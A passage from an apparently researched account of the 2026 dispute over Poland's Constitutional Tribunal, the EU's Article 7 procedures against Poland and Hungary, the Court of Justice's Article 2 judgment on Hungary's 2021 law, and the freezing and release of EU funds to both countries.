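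The five took their oaths in parliament instead. Siedlecka (2026) reports in *Bitwa o TK. Zmęczenie wojną Święczkowskiego rośnie* that the last of them, the former minister Maciej Berek, took his a day after the Venice Commission published an opinion on the president's role, and in the way the Commission recommended. Święczkowski still would not let the five work.

On 30 October the eight entered the building under escort from the State Protection Service, while riot police held back protesters. Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, one of the five without a presidential oath, claimed the right to lead the Tribunal because she had the longest judicial career among them. She suspended Święczkowski and his deputy, Bartłomiej Sochański, for a month, and police kept both men out. Nawrocki broke off a trip to Senegal, entered the building that night and clashed physically with Korwin-Piotrowska, according to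 Notes from Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court holds first meeting after takeover by government-backed judges* (2026). Nawrocki and Święczkowski called the takeover a coup.

The eight then had to show that they could act for the Tribunal. A general assembly needs two thirds of the judges, normally ten of 15, and only the eight came on 3 November. According to Szczerbiak (2026), in *What is at stake in Poland's constitutional tribunal dispute?*, their supporters reached a quorum by leaving out Święczkowski, Sochański and the last judge in a disputed 2015 seat. That reduced the total to 12, and two thirds of 12 is eight. Two of the three exclusions rested on a suspension that Korwin-Piotrowska had ordered four days earlier.

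The Court of Justice had faulted the 2016 assembly because one judge was absent and most of those present refused to vote. Seven judges were absent from the 2026 assembly. If the court applied the same scrutiny to the new leadership, it might well find irregularities there too. But it would also have to consider that parliament had elected all eight to vacant seats and that the president and Święczkowski had blocked five of them.

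Koncewicz (2026), in *On the Tragic Constitutional Price of Doing Nothing*, defends Korwin-Piotrowska. He argues that asking only whether the procedure was correct suits ordinary times, and that Poland's are not ordinary. Baka made much the same case for Hungary's constitutional amendment. The argument has some force in Poland, since every lawful route ran through a president who refused to cooperate or through the Tribunal itself. Szczerbiak sets out both camps' reasoning and sees a risk that Poland will settle into two legal orders, in which a judge's authority depends on which party one supports.

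Święczkowski asked the Strasbourg court for an emergency order to stop the proceedings against him, although the Tribunal under his predecessor had denied that court any say over the Tribunal's judges. The court refused, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional court strips chief justice of immunity to face criminal charges* (2026). It grants such orders only in narrow circumstances, so the refusal does not mean that it approved of the takeover. On 18 November the eight lifted his immunity so that prosecutors could charge him, and by 27 November they had suspended him for 12 months, according to Notes from Poland's *Disputed Polish constitutional court announces 12-month suspension of chief justice* (2026). He rejects all these decisions.

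On 4 December the eight met again and agreed to assign cases to judges in alphabetical order, with written reasons for any exception. They said the old leadership had often broken the rules when choosing panels. The two sides disagree even on the size of the backlog, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Tysiące spraw czekają w TK. Ośmioro sędziów zdecydowało o ważnych zmianach* (2026). Korwin-Piotrowska counted 1,171 cases in early November, while Święczkowski says only about 300 truly await a decision.

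After Nawrocki vetoed a bill that would have restored the abortion rules in force before 2020, Tusk said that the Tribunal should take up the rights and safety of Polish women. In the newspaper column *To bardzo zła informacja dla obywateli*, Kataryna (2026) objects that the government has begun to use the Tribunal to cancel presidential vetoes. If the eight rule on abortion, the opposition can refuse to recognise the ruling because of how the eight took control of the Tribunal, much as Tusk's government refused to recognise the Tribunal's rulings under Przyłębska and Święczkowski.

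## The Article 7 procedures against Poland and Hungary

Under Article 7 of the EU treaty, the other member states decide the case, whereas judges decided the disputes over Baka, the disciplinary chamber and Poland's Constitutional Tribunal. It is the only procedure that can suspend a government's voting rights in the Council. The Commission started it against Poland in December 2017, and the European Parliament started it against Hungary in September 2018. The Council never voted on either case.

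### Three stages and their majorities

At the clear-risk stage, the Council decides whether there is "a clear risk of a serious breach" of the EU's founding values. It must hear the accused state first, and may send it recommendations by the same majority it needs for a finding of clear risk. That finding carries no penalty. At the breach stage, the heads of state or government in the European Council decide whether the breach is "serious and persistent". Only then can the Council suspend some of the state's rights, including its vote. Under the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, the state must still meet all its obligations during the suspension.

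| Stage | Who can start it | Parliament's consent | Who decides | Votes needed with one of 27 states accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear risk, Article 7(1) | Nine states, the Parliament or the Commission | Required | Council | 21 of 26 |
| Serious and persistent breach, Article 7(2) | Nine states or the Commission | Required | European Council | All 26, except that abstentions do not block |
| Sanctions, Article 7(3) | Possible only after a finding of breach | Not required | Council | 19 of 26, with 65% of their population |

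The first threshold is 21 states. Article 354 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, in the text from EUR-Lex, leaves the accused state out of the count, and four fifths of 26 is 20.8. Many accounts give the threshold as 22, which is four fifths of 27 (21.6) rounded up. If five governments side with the accused state, the other 21 can still make the finding, but they would be one vote short with a threshold of 22.

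At the clear-risk stage, the majority is a share of all the members counted, so an abstention hurts the proposal as much as a vote against it. But at the breach stage, abstentions do not prevent a decision under Article 354, so a government that wants to protect an ally has to vote no openly.

Sanctions require the support of 72% of the other member states, representing 65% of the population of the states taking part, according to ECNL (2025), a centre for non-profit law. That means at least 19 of the 26 other states.

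### How two accused states can protect each other

The European Council can find that Hungary has committed a serious and persistent breach only if all 26 other states agree, so Poland alone could block the finding. Hungary could do the same for Poland. The Council needs only 19 states to suspend either country's voting rights, but it cannot act without a finding of breach. Two governments could therefore shield each other for as long as both stay in power, even if the other 25 states want to act.

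Orbán promised in 2017 to block sanctions against Poland, and Poland's government made Hungary the same promise in 2018. The two governments protected each other for more than five years, until Tusk took office in Poland in December 2023. By then Robert Fico was again prime minister of Slovakia, and in January 2024 he said that he too would not agree to punish Hungary.

Lawyers could argue that both accused states should be excluded from both votes, but Article 354 excludes only "the Member State in question", and a government that lost its veto this way would probably sue. Changing the rule would be even harder. The treaties have a simplified method for relaxing voting requirements, but under Article 353 it cannot be used to change Article 354 (EUR-Lex). The rule could therefore be changed only by an ordinary treaty amendment, which every member state must ratify, including the accused one.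 Any scheme in which every other government must agree before one of them loses a right, including a scheme for sharing AI keys, would have the same problem.

### Poland from 2017 to 2024

The Commission opened the Polish case after nearly two years of talks with the Law and Justice government. Its proposal covered the Constitutional Tribunal and the laws on the Supreme Court, the ordinary courts and the National Council of the Judiciary. The Council held hearings, but Poland continued its overhaul of the courts. The disciplinary chamber and the muzzle law took effect while the procedure was pending.

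In May 2024, five months after Tusk took office, the Commission withdrew its proposal, which ended the case. The Commission concluded that there was no longer a clear risk, pointing to the government's action plan, its first measures and its promise to carry out European judgments. Poland's parliament had not yet repaired any of the main captured bodies. A year and a half later, the Court of Justice found that the Constitutional Tribunal, one of the institutions that had prompted the procedure, was still not an independent court.

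### Hungary and nine hearings

The European Parliament opened the Hungarian case on 12 September 2018, based on a report by Judith Sargentini, a Dutch Green member. The vote was 448 to 197, with 48 abstentions. Article 354 requires two thirds of the votes cast. Hungary asked the Court of Justice to annul the result because the Parliament had not counted the abstentions. Counting them would have reduced support to just under 65%. The court ruled in June 2021 that an abstention is not a vote cast.

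By November 2025 the Council had held nine formal hearings, but there had been no progress on most of the concerns, Michael McGrath, the commissioner for justice, told the Parliament (bne IntelliNews, *EU commissioner says EC still shares concerns that triggered Article 7 procedure*, 2025). The Council had not sent Hungary any recommendations. In the second half of 2024 Hungary held the Council's rotating presidency, which draws up the agenda. Under pressure from Germany and other states, it put its own case on the agenda, but ministers only took stock and decided nothing (Political Capital, *Proceedings against Hungary continue as Schengen deal nears for Bulgaria and Romania*).

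The mutual veto cannot explain this, because it applies only at the breach stage. According to a summary on Parltrack, a site that tracks the Parliament's files, the Parliament had reminded the Council that it did not need unanimity to find a clear risk or to issue recommendations with deadlines. Governments probably had several reasons to avoid a vote. If fewer than 21 had voted yes, Orbán could have said that Europe had cleared him. A finding of clear risk would have had no direct effect, and it might have made him harder to deal with when the EU needed his agreement on matters such as sanctions against Russia and aid to Ukraine.

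On 25 November 2025 the European Parliament voted by 415 to 193, with 28 abstentions, to ask the Commission and the member states to start the breach stage, which it cannot start itself. The Parliament's *Existence of a clear risk of a serious breach by Hungary* (2025) describes a "hybrid regime of electoral autocracy" and holds that the Commission and the Council contributed to the decline by failing to act decisively. It adds that further delay would put the Council in breach of the rule of law. Sophie Wilmès, a Belgian member who supported the move, argued that Hungarian citizens were suffering while the EU hesitated. Neither the Commission nor the required nine member states took up the request before Hungary's election in April.

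The investigative site VSquare reported that Orbán had come to see the procedure as a real threat, because Tisza could present the election as a referendum on EU membership if the EU moved towards suspending Hungary's vote. But the procedure did not lead him to change the laws at issue. The money the EU was withholding gave him a more immediate reason to act, as the 2023 judicial reform had shown.

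### Closing the Hungarian case

Magyar's government wants the case closed. At the Council meeting on 16 June 2026, it presented its plans for addressing the concerns of the Parliament and the other states (Council of the EU, 2026). Ministers again made no decision. Because the Parliament opened the case, it would first have to withdraw its proposal by a two-thirds majority, and the Council would then have to close the file.

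Within weeks of the election, Manfred Weber called for the proceedings against Hungary to be closed. He leads the European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in the Parliament, to which Tisza belongs. In *End Article 7 proceedings against Hungary*, the EPP Group argues that Hungary is no longer breaching the EU's values and that the proceedings concern past violations.

Hungarian human rights organisations disagreed, although they had spent years documenting Orbán's conduct. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Flash Report on the Article 7 Procedure* (2026), published on 8 June, called a decision at that point premature because the member states could not yet know how the promised reforms would work in practice. It reviews 13 areas, from judicial independence to Roma rights, and argues that the procedure still matters partly because it covers some issues that no other EU procedure does.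 It also points out that the new majority can amend the constitution alone, so democracy would depend on that majority's self-restraint until lasting safeguards were in place.

The Parliament planned a fact-finding visit for late October. In September Tineke Strik, the Dutch Green member in charge of the file, expected her report in early 2027, though some officials thought the case could end in December (Genovese, 2026, *MEPs on track to end article 7 'nuclear option' against Hungary*). Strik's checklist included repealing the 2021 law restricting minors' access to material about homosexuality. The government had not repealed it or said it would.

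Genovese gives the necessary majority as 480 of 719 members, which is right if everybody votes. Article 354 requires two thirds of the votes cast, which must also be a majority of all members. The EPP has 184 seats, and the groups to its right, which have always opposed the procedure, have almost 200. Together they would reach two thirds only if fewer than about 580 members voted for or against, so in practice they need the Socialists or the liberal Renew group. On 7 December the Socialists were asking Magyar for further democratic reforms first. Euronews' *Socialists put brakes on Hungary's bid to end EU rule-of-law scrutiny* (2026) reported that the question had by then become linked to negotiations over the Parliament's mid-term reshuffle.

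### The charge of double standards

Fidesz called the procedure political from the start. In the November 2025 debate, one of its members, Kinga Gál, described a 15-year witch hunt based on accusations by activist groups. Another, Csaba Dömötör, complained that the Parliament produced a report discrediting Hungary before every general election.

The push to close the Hungarian case gave critics a stronger argument. The European Conservative's *Brussels’ Double Standards Exposed as It Prepares To Drop Hungary Case* points out that Weber was willing to accept a "commitment" to European values instead of reforms from a government whose party belongs to his own group, the EPP. It adds that in 2024 the Commission closed the Polish case and started to release money when the reforms promised by Tusk, whose party is also in the EPP, had not yet been made. The magazine argues that the EU is not applying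 the procedure impartially if elections can start or stop it.

After the ninth hearing, Denmark's Europe minister, Marie Bjerre, had already said that Hungary was wrong to consider the procedure politically motivated, according to Agence Europe's *“Hungary continues to reject concerns”, laments Marie Bjerre*. Her denial proves little because her government was involved, but there is better evidence against bias. In September 2018, most EPP members who voted supported opening the case against Fidesz, even though it belonged to the EPP. The Greens, who led the case against Orbán, may also vote against closing it under Magyar.

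The wording of Article 7(1) offers a partial defence of closing cases early. The Council has to assess a risk rather than a past breach, so a new government's intentions matter, and one that promises to obey court judgments poses less risk than one that promises to defy them. This defence is weaker for Poland, where the new government could not pass its reforms and the captured Tribunal was still issuing rulings. The Commission could have kept the Polish case open until parliament had changed some laws, which would have done little harm to a government that shared its aims. The next government accused under Article 7 can fairly complain that the Commission closed Poland's case on the strength of a plan.

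### A judgment that needed no vote by governments

Article 7 depends on governments that are reluctant to condemn one another. The Court of Justice opened a way around them on 21 April 2026 with its judgment in case C-769/22, *Commission v Hungary*. It found for the first time that a member state had breached Article 2 of the EU treaty, which lists the EU's founding values, as a ground separate from any other rule.

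Hungary's law of June 2021, whose title referred to paedophile offenders, applied to child protection, advertising, broadcasting and schools. It restricted content that portrayed or promoted homosexuality or gender reassignment. Broadcasters could show the affected programmes only between 22:00 and 05:00. The Commission sent Hungary its first letter a month after parliament adopted the law and took the country to the Court of Justice in December 2022, according to De Groot (2026), in *Hungary's anti-LGBTI law and EU values*. Sixteen member states and the European Parliament supported the Commission, and the full court heard the case.

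The court first found that the law restricted the freedom to provide services in other EU countries, which brought the case within EU law and made the Charter of Fundamental Rights apply. It then found breaches of the Charter's provisions on discrimination, private life, free expression and human dignity. The law presumed that any portrayal of homosexuality harmed children, whatever its content, and its title associated gay and transgender people with convicted paedophiles. Finally, the court held that the provisions formed "a coordinated series of discriminatory measures" and breached Article 2.

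Hungary argued that the treaty provides its own remedy for breaches of these values, in Article 7. This is a serious argument, because the states that wrote Article 7 required four fifths of the Council to find even a risk of a breach and unanimity to find a breach, while an infringement action lets the court condemn a state without either. The court replied that the two procedures have different aims and consequences, so one does not exclude the other. An infringement action can lead to fines but cannot take away a state's vote. *The Never-Ending Story of European Values* (Martín Rodríguez, 2026) examines the constitutional problems of turning Article 2 into a standard for judicial review.

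The court also rejected Hungary's argument from national identity, because the treaty protects only an identity consistent with the common values. The court had given Poland a similar answer over the Constitutional Tribunal four months earlier.

The court limited the new ground to "manifest and particularly serious breaches" so that not every breach of the Charter would also breach Article 2. Breaching several Charter rights may be a sign of such a breach but is not enough. In *Making Article 2 TEU Justiciable*, Río Santos (2026) identifies three things that made the Hungarian law meet this standard. The same prejudiced assumption lay behind its rules in all four areas, Hungary had no scientific evidence for it, and the title linked gay and transgender people with paedophiles. It is unclear how many of these a future law could lack and still breach Article 2.

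The judgment imposed no fine, which would take a second action (Court of Justice of the EU, *Values of the European Union*, 2026). Magyar's government had to repeal the law. Prosecutors dropped charges against the organisers of the Budapest and Pécs Pride marches in June, as Wahl notes, but the law was still in force in September. The EPP was therefore calling for an end to the Article 7 case while Hungary still had the only law that the Court of Justice had ever found to breach Article 2.

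### What the test may mean for captured courts

Since 2018 the Commission has been able to rely on the duty in Article 19 to keep courts independent, so it did not need Article 2 to challenge the Polish disciplinary chamber. But the new ground, Article 2, could help it challenge a whole campaign at once. In 2012 the Commission brought separate cases over the early retirement of Hungarian judges and the removal of Jóri, and none over Baka. Against Poland it needed five judgments on judicial independence, each dealing with part of the overhaul. Lobina and Martínez (2026) see the Hungarian ruling as a template for cases that use several severe violations to prove a pattern. Martínez directs an NGO that had campaigned for states to join the Hungarian case.

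Lucia Serena Rossi, a former judge of the Court of Justice, considers how far the ground might reach in *The Autonomous Role of Article 2 TEU*, a paper for the Swedish Institute for European Policy Studies. She proposes three conditions: a clear regression in protection, violations on a significant scale, and a significant impact on society. Removing a large share of a country's senior judges would probably meet the first two. The third may be harder to prove, since most people who go to court have disputes in which the government takes no interest. Rossi accepts that a state could seriously breach judicial independence while most trials remained fair, as is the case with many captured courts.

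The word "manifest" could be a bigger obstacle. Hungary put its premise into the text and title of the law, but governments that capture courts rarely announce it. They lower a retirement age, reorganise a council or fill vacancies as they arise, and they can often cite another country that did something similar. The court's emphasis on coordination helps, because measures that look defensible one by one may not look defensible together. But proving a plan would raise the question of motive, which the Commission avoided in the Klubrádió case.

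Article 2 might also protect institutions whose independence no specific EU rule requires, such as an ombudsman or an election commission. Rossi thinks that gross violations of election law, or a coup, could justify a case based on Article 2 together with Article 49, which sets the conditions for joining the EU. She finds it hard to imagine a case resting on Article 2 alone, since breaches that serious would almost always affect other EU rules.

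A dismissed judge could do little with the ruling directly. In Rossi's view, Article 2 does not have direct effect, so a person cannot rely on it alone before a national court, although a court can use it to interpret provisions that do have direct effect, such as Article 19. Only the Commission or another member state can bring an infringement action. In the Hungarian case, four years and ten months passed between the adoption of the law and the judgment, longer than Baka had left in office when parliament removed him.

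## Frozen EU money in Hungary and Poland

The EU can withhold money from a member state without the unanimous vote that Article 7 requires. From 2022 it withheld sums far larger than any fine. In late 2023 it was holding back about €137 billion from Poland and roughly €30 billion from Hungary. Orbán's government changed several laws to get some of its share, and Poland's Law and Justice government closed the disciplinary chamber to help unlock the recovery money. Both left many of the EU's demands unmet, and most of the money stayed blocked until they lost power.

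### Three sets of rules

The blocked money came mainly from two sources. Cohesion funds pay for roads, schools, hospitals and business support, mostly in poorer regions. The state spends first and the EU reimburses it. The EU created the Recovery and Resilience Facility (the recovery fund) in 2021 to help economies after the pandemic. It pays grants and loans once a state has completed agreed steps, called milestones and targets. Three sets of rules let the EU hold this money back.

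| | Conditionality Regulation | Charter condition | Recovery fund milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Regulation 2020/2092 | Regulation 2021/1060 on cohesion and related funds, Articles 9 and 15 | Regulation 2021/241 and each state's recovery plan |
| Trigger | A breach of the rule of law that harms the EU budget, or seriously risks harming it, in a sufficiently direct way | The state does not ensure respect for the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights when it spends the funds | The state has not completed the steps in its plan |
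| Who decides | The Council, by qualified majority, on a Commission proposal | The Commission | The Commission, after a committee of national officials gives an opinion |
| Hungary | About €6.3 billion | About €22 billion at first, including the €6.3 billion | About €10 billion |
| Poland | Never used | About €76.5 billion | About €59.8 billion |

The sums for Hungary overlap because the EU could block the same cohesion money under two rules at once. Published totals also differ. Maurice put the money withheld from Hungary in April 2026 at about €18 billion, while *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy* (Uitz, 2026) estimates €35 billion. Most of the difference probably comes from €17 billion in defence loans, which Uitz lists among the money Magyar hoped to obtain.

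The rules also differ in what happens if nobody acts. Under the Conditionality Regulation, the EU keeps paying until a majority in the Council stops it. Under the Charter condition and the recovery fund, the EU withholds the money until the Commission accepts that the state has met the conditions. In the second case delay costs the government money, whereas in an infringement action delay helps it. But the Commission can release cohesion money under the Charter condition on its own, so a government that can veto something else the EU wants can bargain with the Commission for the money.

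### A regulation limited to the budget

In 2020, Hungary and Poland threatened to block the EU's seven-year budget and recovery fund over the proposed Conditionality Regulation. To win their support, the other leaders agreed that the Commission would not use the regulation until the Court of Justice had ruled on its legality. The regulation took effect in January 2021. Both governments sued, and the Commission took no formal step under it for almost 16 months.

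The court dismissed both challenges on 16 February 2022, in cases C-156/21 and C-157/21. Hungary and Poland had argued that the regulation was a way around Article 7, which was deliberately made hard to use. They also argued that the EU's power to write budget rules did not extend to judging the rule of law, and that the term was too vague to carry penalties. The court answered that the regulation protects the budget and does not punish breaches of the rule of law for their own sake. The EU depends on national authorities to spend its money lawfully, on prosecutors to pursue fraud and on independent courts to review both, so a breach by any of them can cost the EU money. Article 7 covers all the EU's values, whether or not a breach affects the budget, so in the court's view the two procedures have different purposes.

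The Court's reasoning in upholding the regulation also limits its use. The Commission must show a genuine link between the breach and the budget, and the measures must be proportionate to the financial effect, however grave the breach is otherwise. Dismissing a chief judge for his speeches, as in Baka's case, would not be enough unless the Commission showed that the courts' loss of independence had put EU money at risk. Such a case is conceivable, because the regulation lists threats to judicial independence among the possible breaches. But the Commission brought an easier case against Hungary, about corruption, and never used the regulation against Poland, where the courts were the main complaint.

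### Hungary in 2022

The Commission opened the Hungarian case on 27 April 2022, just over three weeks after Orbán won his fourth election in a row. It objected to how Hungary awarded public contracts, handled conflicts of interest, and fought and prosecuted corruption. Hungary offered 17 remedial measures. The best known was an Integrity Authority, a new body that looks for fraud and conflicts of interest in the spending of EU money. In September the Commission proposed to suspend about €7.5 billion, which was 65% of the EU's commitments to three cohesion programmes.

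The Council settled on a 55% suspension, worth about €6.3 billion, on 15 December 2022. Hungary got some credit for the measures it had adopted, but the decision was also part of a wider negotiation. Hungary dropped its vetoes on an €18 billion loan to Ukraine and on a minimum tax for large companies, and the other governments approved its recovery plan. The European Parliament (2026) later argued that the Council could suspend more than 55%, and regretted that the Commission treated the regulation as a "last resort instrument".

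The Council also barred new EU funding for Hungary's public interest trusts. Orbán's government had transferred most of the state universities to these foundations, and politicians from the governing party sat on some of their boards. The universities lost access to new grants from the EU's student exchange programme, Erasmus+, and its research programme, Horizon Europe.

The EU attached its demands about the courts to the rest of the money. None of the four complaints behind the suspension concerned a judge who had lost a post. The Commission approved ten programmes that year but refused to reimburse Hungary's spending under them until it met the Charter condition. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta proposes that the Court of Justice annul* (2026), the Commission saw four major deficiencies, which concerned judicial independence, academic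 freedom, the 2021 law on the portrayal of homosexuality and the right to asylum. The recovery plan added 27 "super-milestones", which Hungary had to reach before it could claim any regular payment. Four were about the courts and most of the others about corruption.

### The judicial reform of 2023 and the €10.2 billion

Hungary's parliament passed its judicial reform in May 2023. The reform gave the National Judicial Council, which judges elect from among themselves, more powers over the National Judicial Office, the body that Baka had warned against in 2011. Public authorities could no longer ask the Constitutional Court to overturn final judgments against them. The Kúria could no longer declare it unlawful for a lower judge to refer a question to the Court of Justice. Parliament could no longer elect a president of the Kúria against the judges' council's advice, as it had elected the incumbent.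 These were real changes, and parliament made them within five months of the EU blocking Hungary's money.

On 13 December 2023 the Commission decided that Hungary now met the judicial part of the Charter condition. The decision made Hungary eligible for about €10.2 billion, though the €6.3 billion stayed suspended, according to Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023). EU leaders met the next day to decide whether to open accession talks with Ukraine, which Orbán had said he would block. He left the room, and the other 26 agreed to open them. That night he vetoed €50 billion in aid to Ukraine, and he accepted it only in February 2024. If the Commission was trying to buy his cooperation, it got only one of the two decisions the EU needed at that summit.

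Hungary also received some recovery money at the end of 2023, although it had not met the 27 super-milestones. The Commission approved a €920 million advance under an energy programme because the programme's rules made it automatic. Euronews (2023) quoted a spokesperson who denied that the Commission was sending any message about the rule of law and said it could deduct the advance later if Hungary failed to comply.

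Less than three weeks after the Commission's decision, the Kúria's new case allocation rules dissolved the panel headed by András Kovács. The EU had got Hungary to change how parliament would choose the Kúria's next president, but the sitting president still controlled which judges heard which cases.

### The Parliament's lawsuit

The European Parliament sued the Commission on 25 March 2024 and asked the Court of Justice to annul the release of frozen funds to Hungary. It argued that the Commission had misapplied the law, failed to give reasons and misused its powers. On the last point, Daniel Freund, a German Green MEP who helped to start the lawsuit, asked in *Hearing at the European Court of Justice begins* (2025) whether the Commission had used EU funds to buy Orbán's approval.

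Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the court on 12 February 2026 to annul the decision. In the paragraphs reproduced in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-225/24 / Opinion* (2026), she reasoned that the Commission has discretion when it sets the conditions for payment, but in principle none when it later checks whether a state has met them. She allowed one exception, for what she called "adjustments for reality". The Commission may release money although a condition is not fully met, or refuse it because the state has undermined its own reforms in some new way, but it must explain why so that a court can review the choice.

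Under the Commission's own 2022 decisions, Hungary had to put the listed amendments in place, and they had to be "being applied". In court the Commission replied that the reform had entered into force before the money was released, and that a nine-month transition concerned only the management and organisation of the judges' council. It called the rules on electing the council marginal. Ćapeta found that the Commission had allowed payment before some of the required reforms were in force or being applied, without explaining why. She also thought it had not properly assessed the changes concerning the Kúria, the appointment of Constitutional Court judges and the obstacles to referring questions to the EU Court of Justice.

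The Commission had also failed to take a newer law into account. On 12 December 2023, the day before the Commission released the money, Hungary's parliament created the Sovereignty Protection Office, with wide powers to investigate people and organisations it suspected of serving foreign interests. The Commission knew of the law. It argued that the European Parliament had shown no connection between the law and judicial independence, but nothing in the decision indicates that the Commission had considered whether there was one.

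Ćapeta rejected the Parliament's claim that the Commission had misused its powers, because the Parliament had not substantiated it enough. The Parliament could point out that Orbán had repeatedly linked aid for Ukraine to Hungary's frozen money, and that the Commission had drafted its decision only in English and made a payment on 27 December, when it does not work. But the Parliament could not examine the letters that the Commission and Hungary exchanged from 11 to 13 December. The timing is suspicious, but a court would need to know why the Commission acted, and those letters were the most likely place to find out.

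Ćapeta sided with the Commission on the president of the Kúria. The European Parliament had complained that he could stay in office indefinitely if the Hungarian parliament failed to agree on a successor. Ćapeta thought this too hypothetical, and added that the Commission could not have demanded his removal anyway, because EU law protects judges from removal. The EU can therefore use money to change the rules for future appointments to a captured court, but not to remove judges already appointed. Poland has the same difficulty with the judges appointed through its reorganised National Council of the Judiciary.

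An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the judges, and the court does not seem to have ruled by early December 2026. Annulment might have little effect on Hungary now, since the reforms have long been in force and the Commission would have to assess them again. It would matter more to the Commission, which would lose most of its freedom to release money on the basis of promised reforms.

### Orbán's last two years

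In 2024 Orbán's government tried to free the universities from the Council's measures by changing the rules on public interest trusts. It notified the Commission of the new law on 2 December. The Commission replied that the law did not sufficiently reduce the risk of conflicts of interest on the trusts' boards, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission considers that Hungary has not sufficiently addressed breaches of the principles*. The measures stayed in place, and Uitz calls the changes cosmetic.

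By 26 February 2026, six weeks before the election, Hungary had lost part of the money for good, but the government had not given up on the rest. Portfolio reported that day that the government was quietly adapting to the Commission's expectations and had put draft changes out for consultation. It also quoted Tibor Navracsics, the minister responsible, as saying that there would be no talks about frozen funds until after the vote.

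### The agreement with Magyar

Commission officials went to Budapest to start technical talks before the new government had formed. On 29 May 2026, less than three weeks after Magyar took office, he and Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced an agreement on €16.4 billion, made up of €10 billion from the recovery fund and two amounts of cohesion money, €4.2 billion and €2.2 billion (Zsiros, 2026, *Hungary unlocks €16.4bn in EU funds after Magyar secures deal with Brussels*). Magyar said he had done in three weeks what Orbán had failed to do in three years. But Hungary had only secured a timetable, and it still had to meet all 27 super-milestones.

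Hungary promised to join the European Public Prosecutor's Office, which prosecutes fraud against the EU budget and which Orbán had refused to join. It also promised to strengthen the Integrity Authority, tighten its procurement rules and phase out the public interest trusts (The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU funding hinges on rule-of-law pledges and reforms*). The Commission had expected trouble from President Sulyok, who could delay bills, but parliament removed him in July.

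Hungary also amended its recovery plan so that it could draw the money in time (Zsiros, 2026, *Hungary says it has met all conditions*). The revised plan included work on the electricity grid, railways and rental housing. While ministers were considering it, the Council of the EU (2026) recorded the Commission's finding that Hungary had not made substantial progress on any of the EU's earlier recommendations on its economy and social policy.

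The deadline for the recovery money was 31 August, three months after the agreement. Parliament amended more than 100 laws over the summer, most of them about the courts and corruption, according to Zsiros. On the last day Dávid Vitézy, the minister in charge of EU funds, announced that Hungary had met every condition.

The suspension under the Conditionality Regulation ended next. The Commission announced on 9 September that Hungary had notified it of its remedies (Law Society Gazette's *Hungary meets EU rule-of-law parameters* (2026)). Two weeks later the Commission found that Hungary had dealt with all four original complaints, and proposed that the Council lift the measures (Xinhua's *EU Commission proposes unlocking 4.2 billion euros in frozen funds for Hungary* (2026)). The Council did so on 13 October. Lifting the measures took about five weeks, compared with nearly eight months to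 impose them. Universities run by the trusts may apply for Erasmus+ and Horizon Europe again, though the government expects them to rejoin only in spring 2027 (Xinhua's *Hungary regains access to 4.2 bln euros in EU funds* (2026)).

### Why €6.3 billion became €4.2 billion

The Council suspended €6.3 billion of Hungary's money in 2022 and restored €4.2 billion in 2026. Hungary lost the other €2.1 billion because of a time limit in the Conditionality Regulation. The EU commits cohesion money in yearly slices, and a state permanently loses a suspended slice if the Council does not lift the suspension within two years of the end of that slice's year. Hungary lost the 2022 slice, about €1 billion, at the end of 2024, and a similar amount for 2023 a year later.

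The October decision ended the 2022 measures entirely and freed only €4.2 billion. The €2.2 billion in the May figures therefore came from money blocked on other grounds, probably the Charter condition, since academic freedom was among the subjects of the May talks. The two sums add up to €6.4 billion, almost exactly the amount suspended in 2022, but Hungary did not get all of that money back.

The loss was the regulation's only permanent financial penalty, and it fell on Hungary's towns, companies and public services. It also gave Magyar a reason to hurry, because under the same rule Hungary would have lost the 2024 portion of its cohesion money at the end of 2026. Zsiros describes that money as having no immediate deadline, which is true only by comparison with the recovery fund.

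### The recovery payment of November 2026

Hungary submitted its only payment request to the recovery fund on 30 September, the last possible day. On 20 November, the Commission made a preliminary finding that Hungary had met 126 of 127 milestones and targets, including those on judicial independence (The Brussels Times' *Hungary’s €10b EU recovery request partly stalls over missed benchmark* (2026)). Hungary had only partly met the remaining one, an interim report on how well its tax rules work. Sources told Euronews that the resulting deduction from the payment would be "minimal" (Euronews' *EU Commission partially clears Hungary’s €10bn recovery fund payment* (2026)).

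After the approval, the Economic and Financial Committee, made up of officials from the member states, had four weeks to give an opinion before the Commission could adopt a payment decision for the steps Hungary had completed (Gaál, 2026, *EU Commission Gives Preliminary Green Light to Hungary’s EUR 10 bln Recovery*). Hungary also had two months to argue about the tax report.

### Poland's recovery plan under Law and Justice

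Poland submitted its recovery plan in May 2021, and the Commission held it back for a year because of the disciplinary chamber. It approved the plan, then worth about €35 billion, on 1 June 2022, with two of its vice-presidents, Frans Timmermans and Margrethe Vestager, voting against. Before Poland could receive regular payments, it had to move judges' disciplinary cases to an independent court, stop treating the content of judgments as an offence and allow judges punished by the old chamber to have their cases reviewed.

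The demand for a review was weaker than the Court of Justice's order of July 2021, which would have let the judges return to work at once, while the plan required them to win a new hearing first. Four European associations of judges sued the Council for approving the plan. The General Court dismissed their case in June 2024 without deciding whether they were right, because the approval did not concern the associations or their members directly enough. So when the Commission and the Council accept too little from a government, the judges harmed may have no way to challenge the decision.

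The law that closed the chamber in June 2022 did not satisfy the Commission. Law and Justice needed a further reform to get the money, and in early 2023 it passed a bill to move disciplinary cases to the Supreme Administrative Court. President Duda referred the bill to the Constitutional Tribunal before signing it. Law and Justice had captured the Tribunal, but its judges were quarrelling over whether Przyłębska's term as president had ended, and for months too few of them would sit. On 11 December 2023, two days before Tusk took office, the Tribunal held the bill unconstitutional.

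The Commission blocked cohesion funds at the same time. In 2022 Poland's own authorities accepted that the country did not yet meet the Charter condition, and the Commission refused to reimburse most spending under programmes worth about €76.5 billion. Poland was also incurring its daily fine until June 2023.

### The release of 2024

Tusk's government applied for its first regular payment from the recovery fund two days after taking office. Poland also received an advance of about €5 billion that December, under the energy programme that gave Hungary its €920 million. On 20 February 2024 the justice minister, Adam Bodnar, presented the other EU governments with an action plan containing nine bills on bodies such as the National Council of the Judiciary, the Supreme Court and the Constitutional Tribunal.

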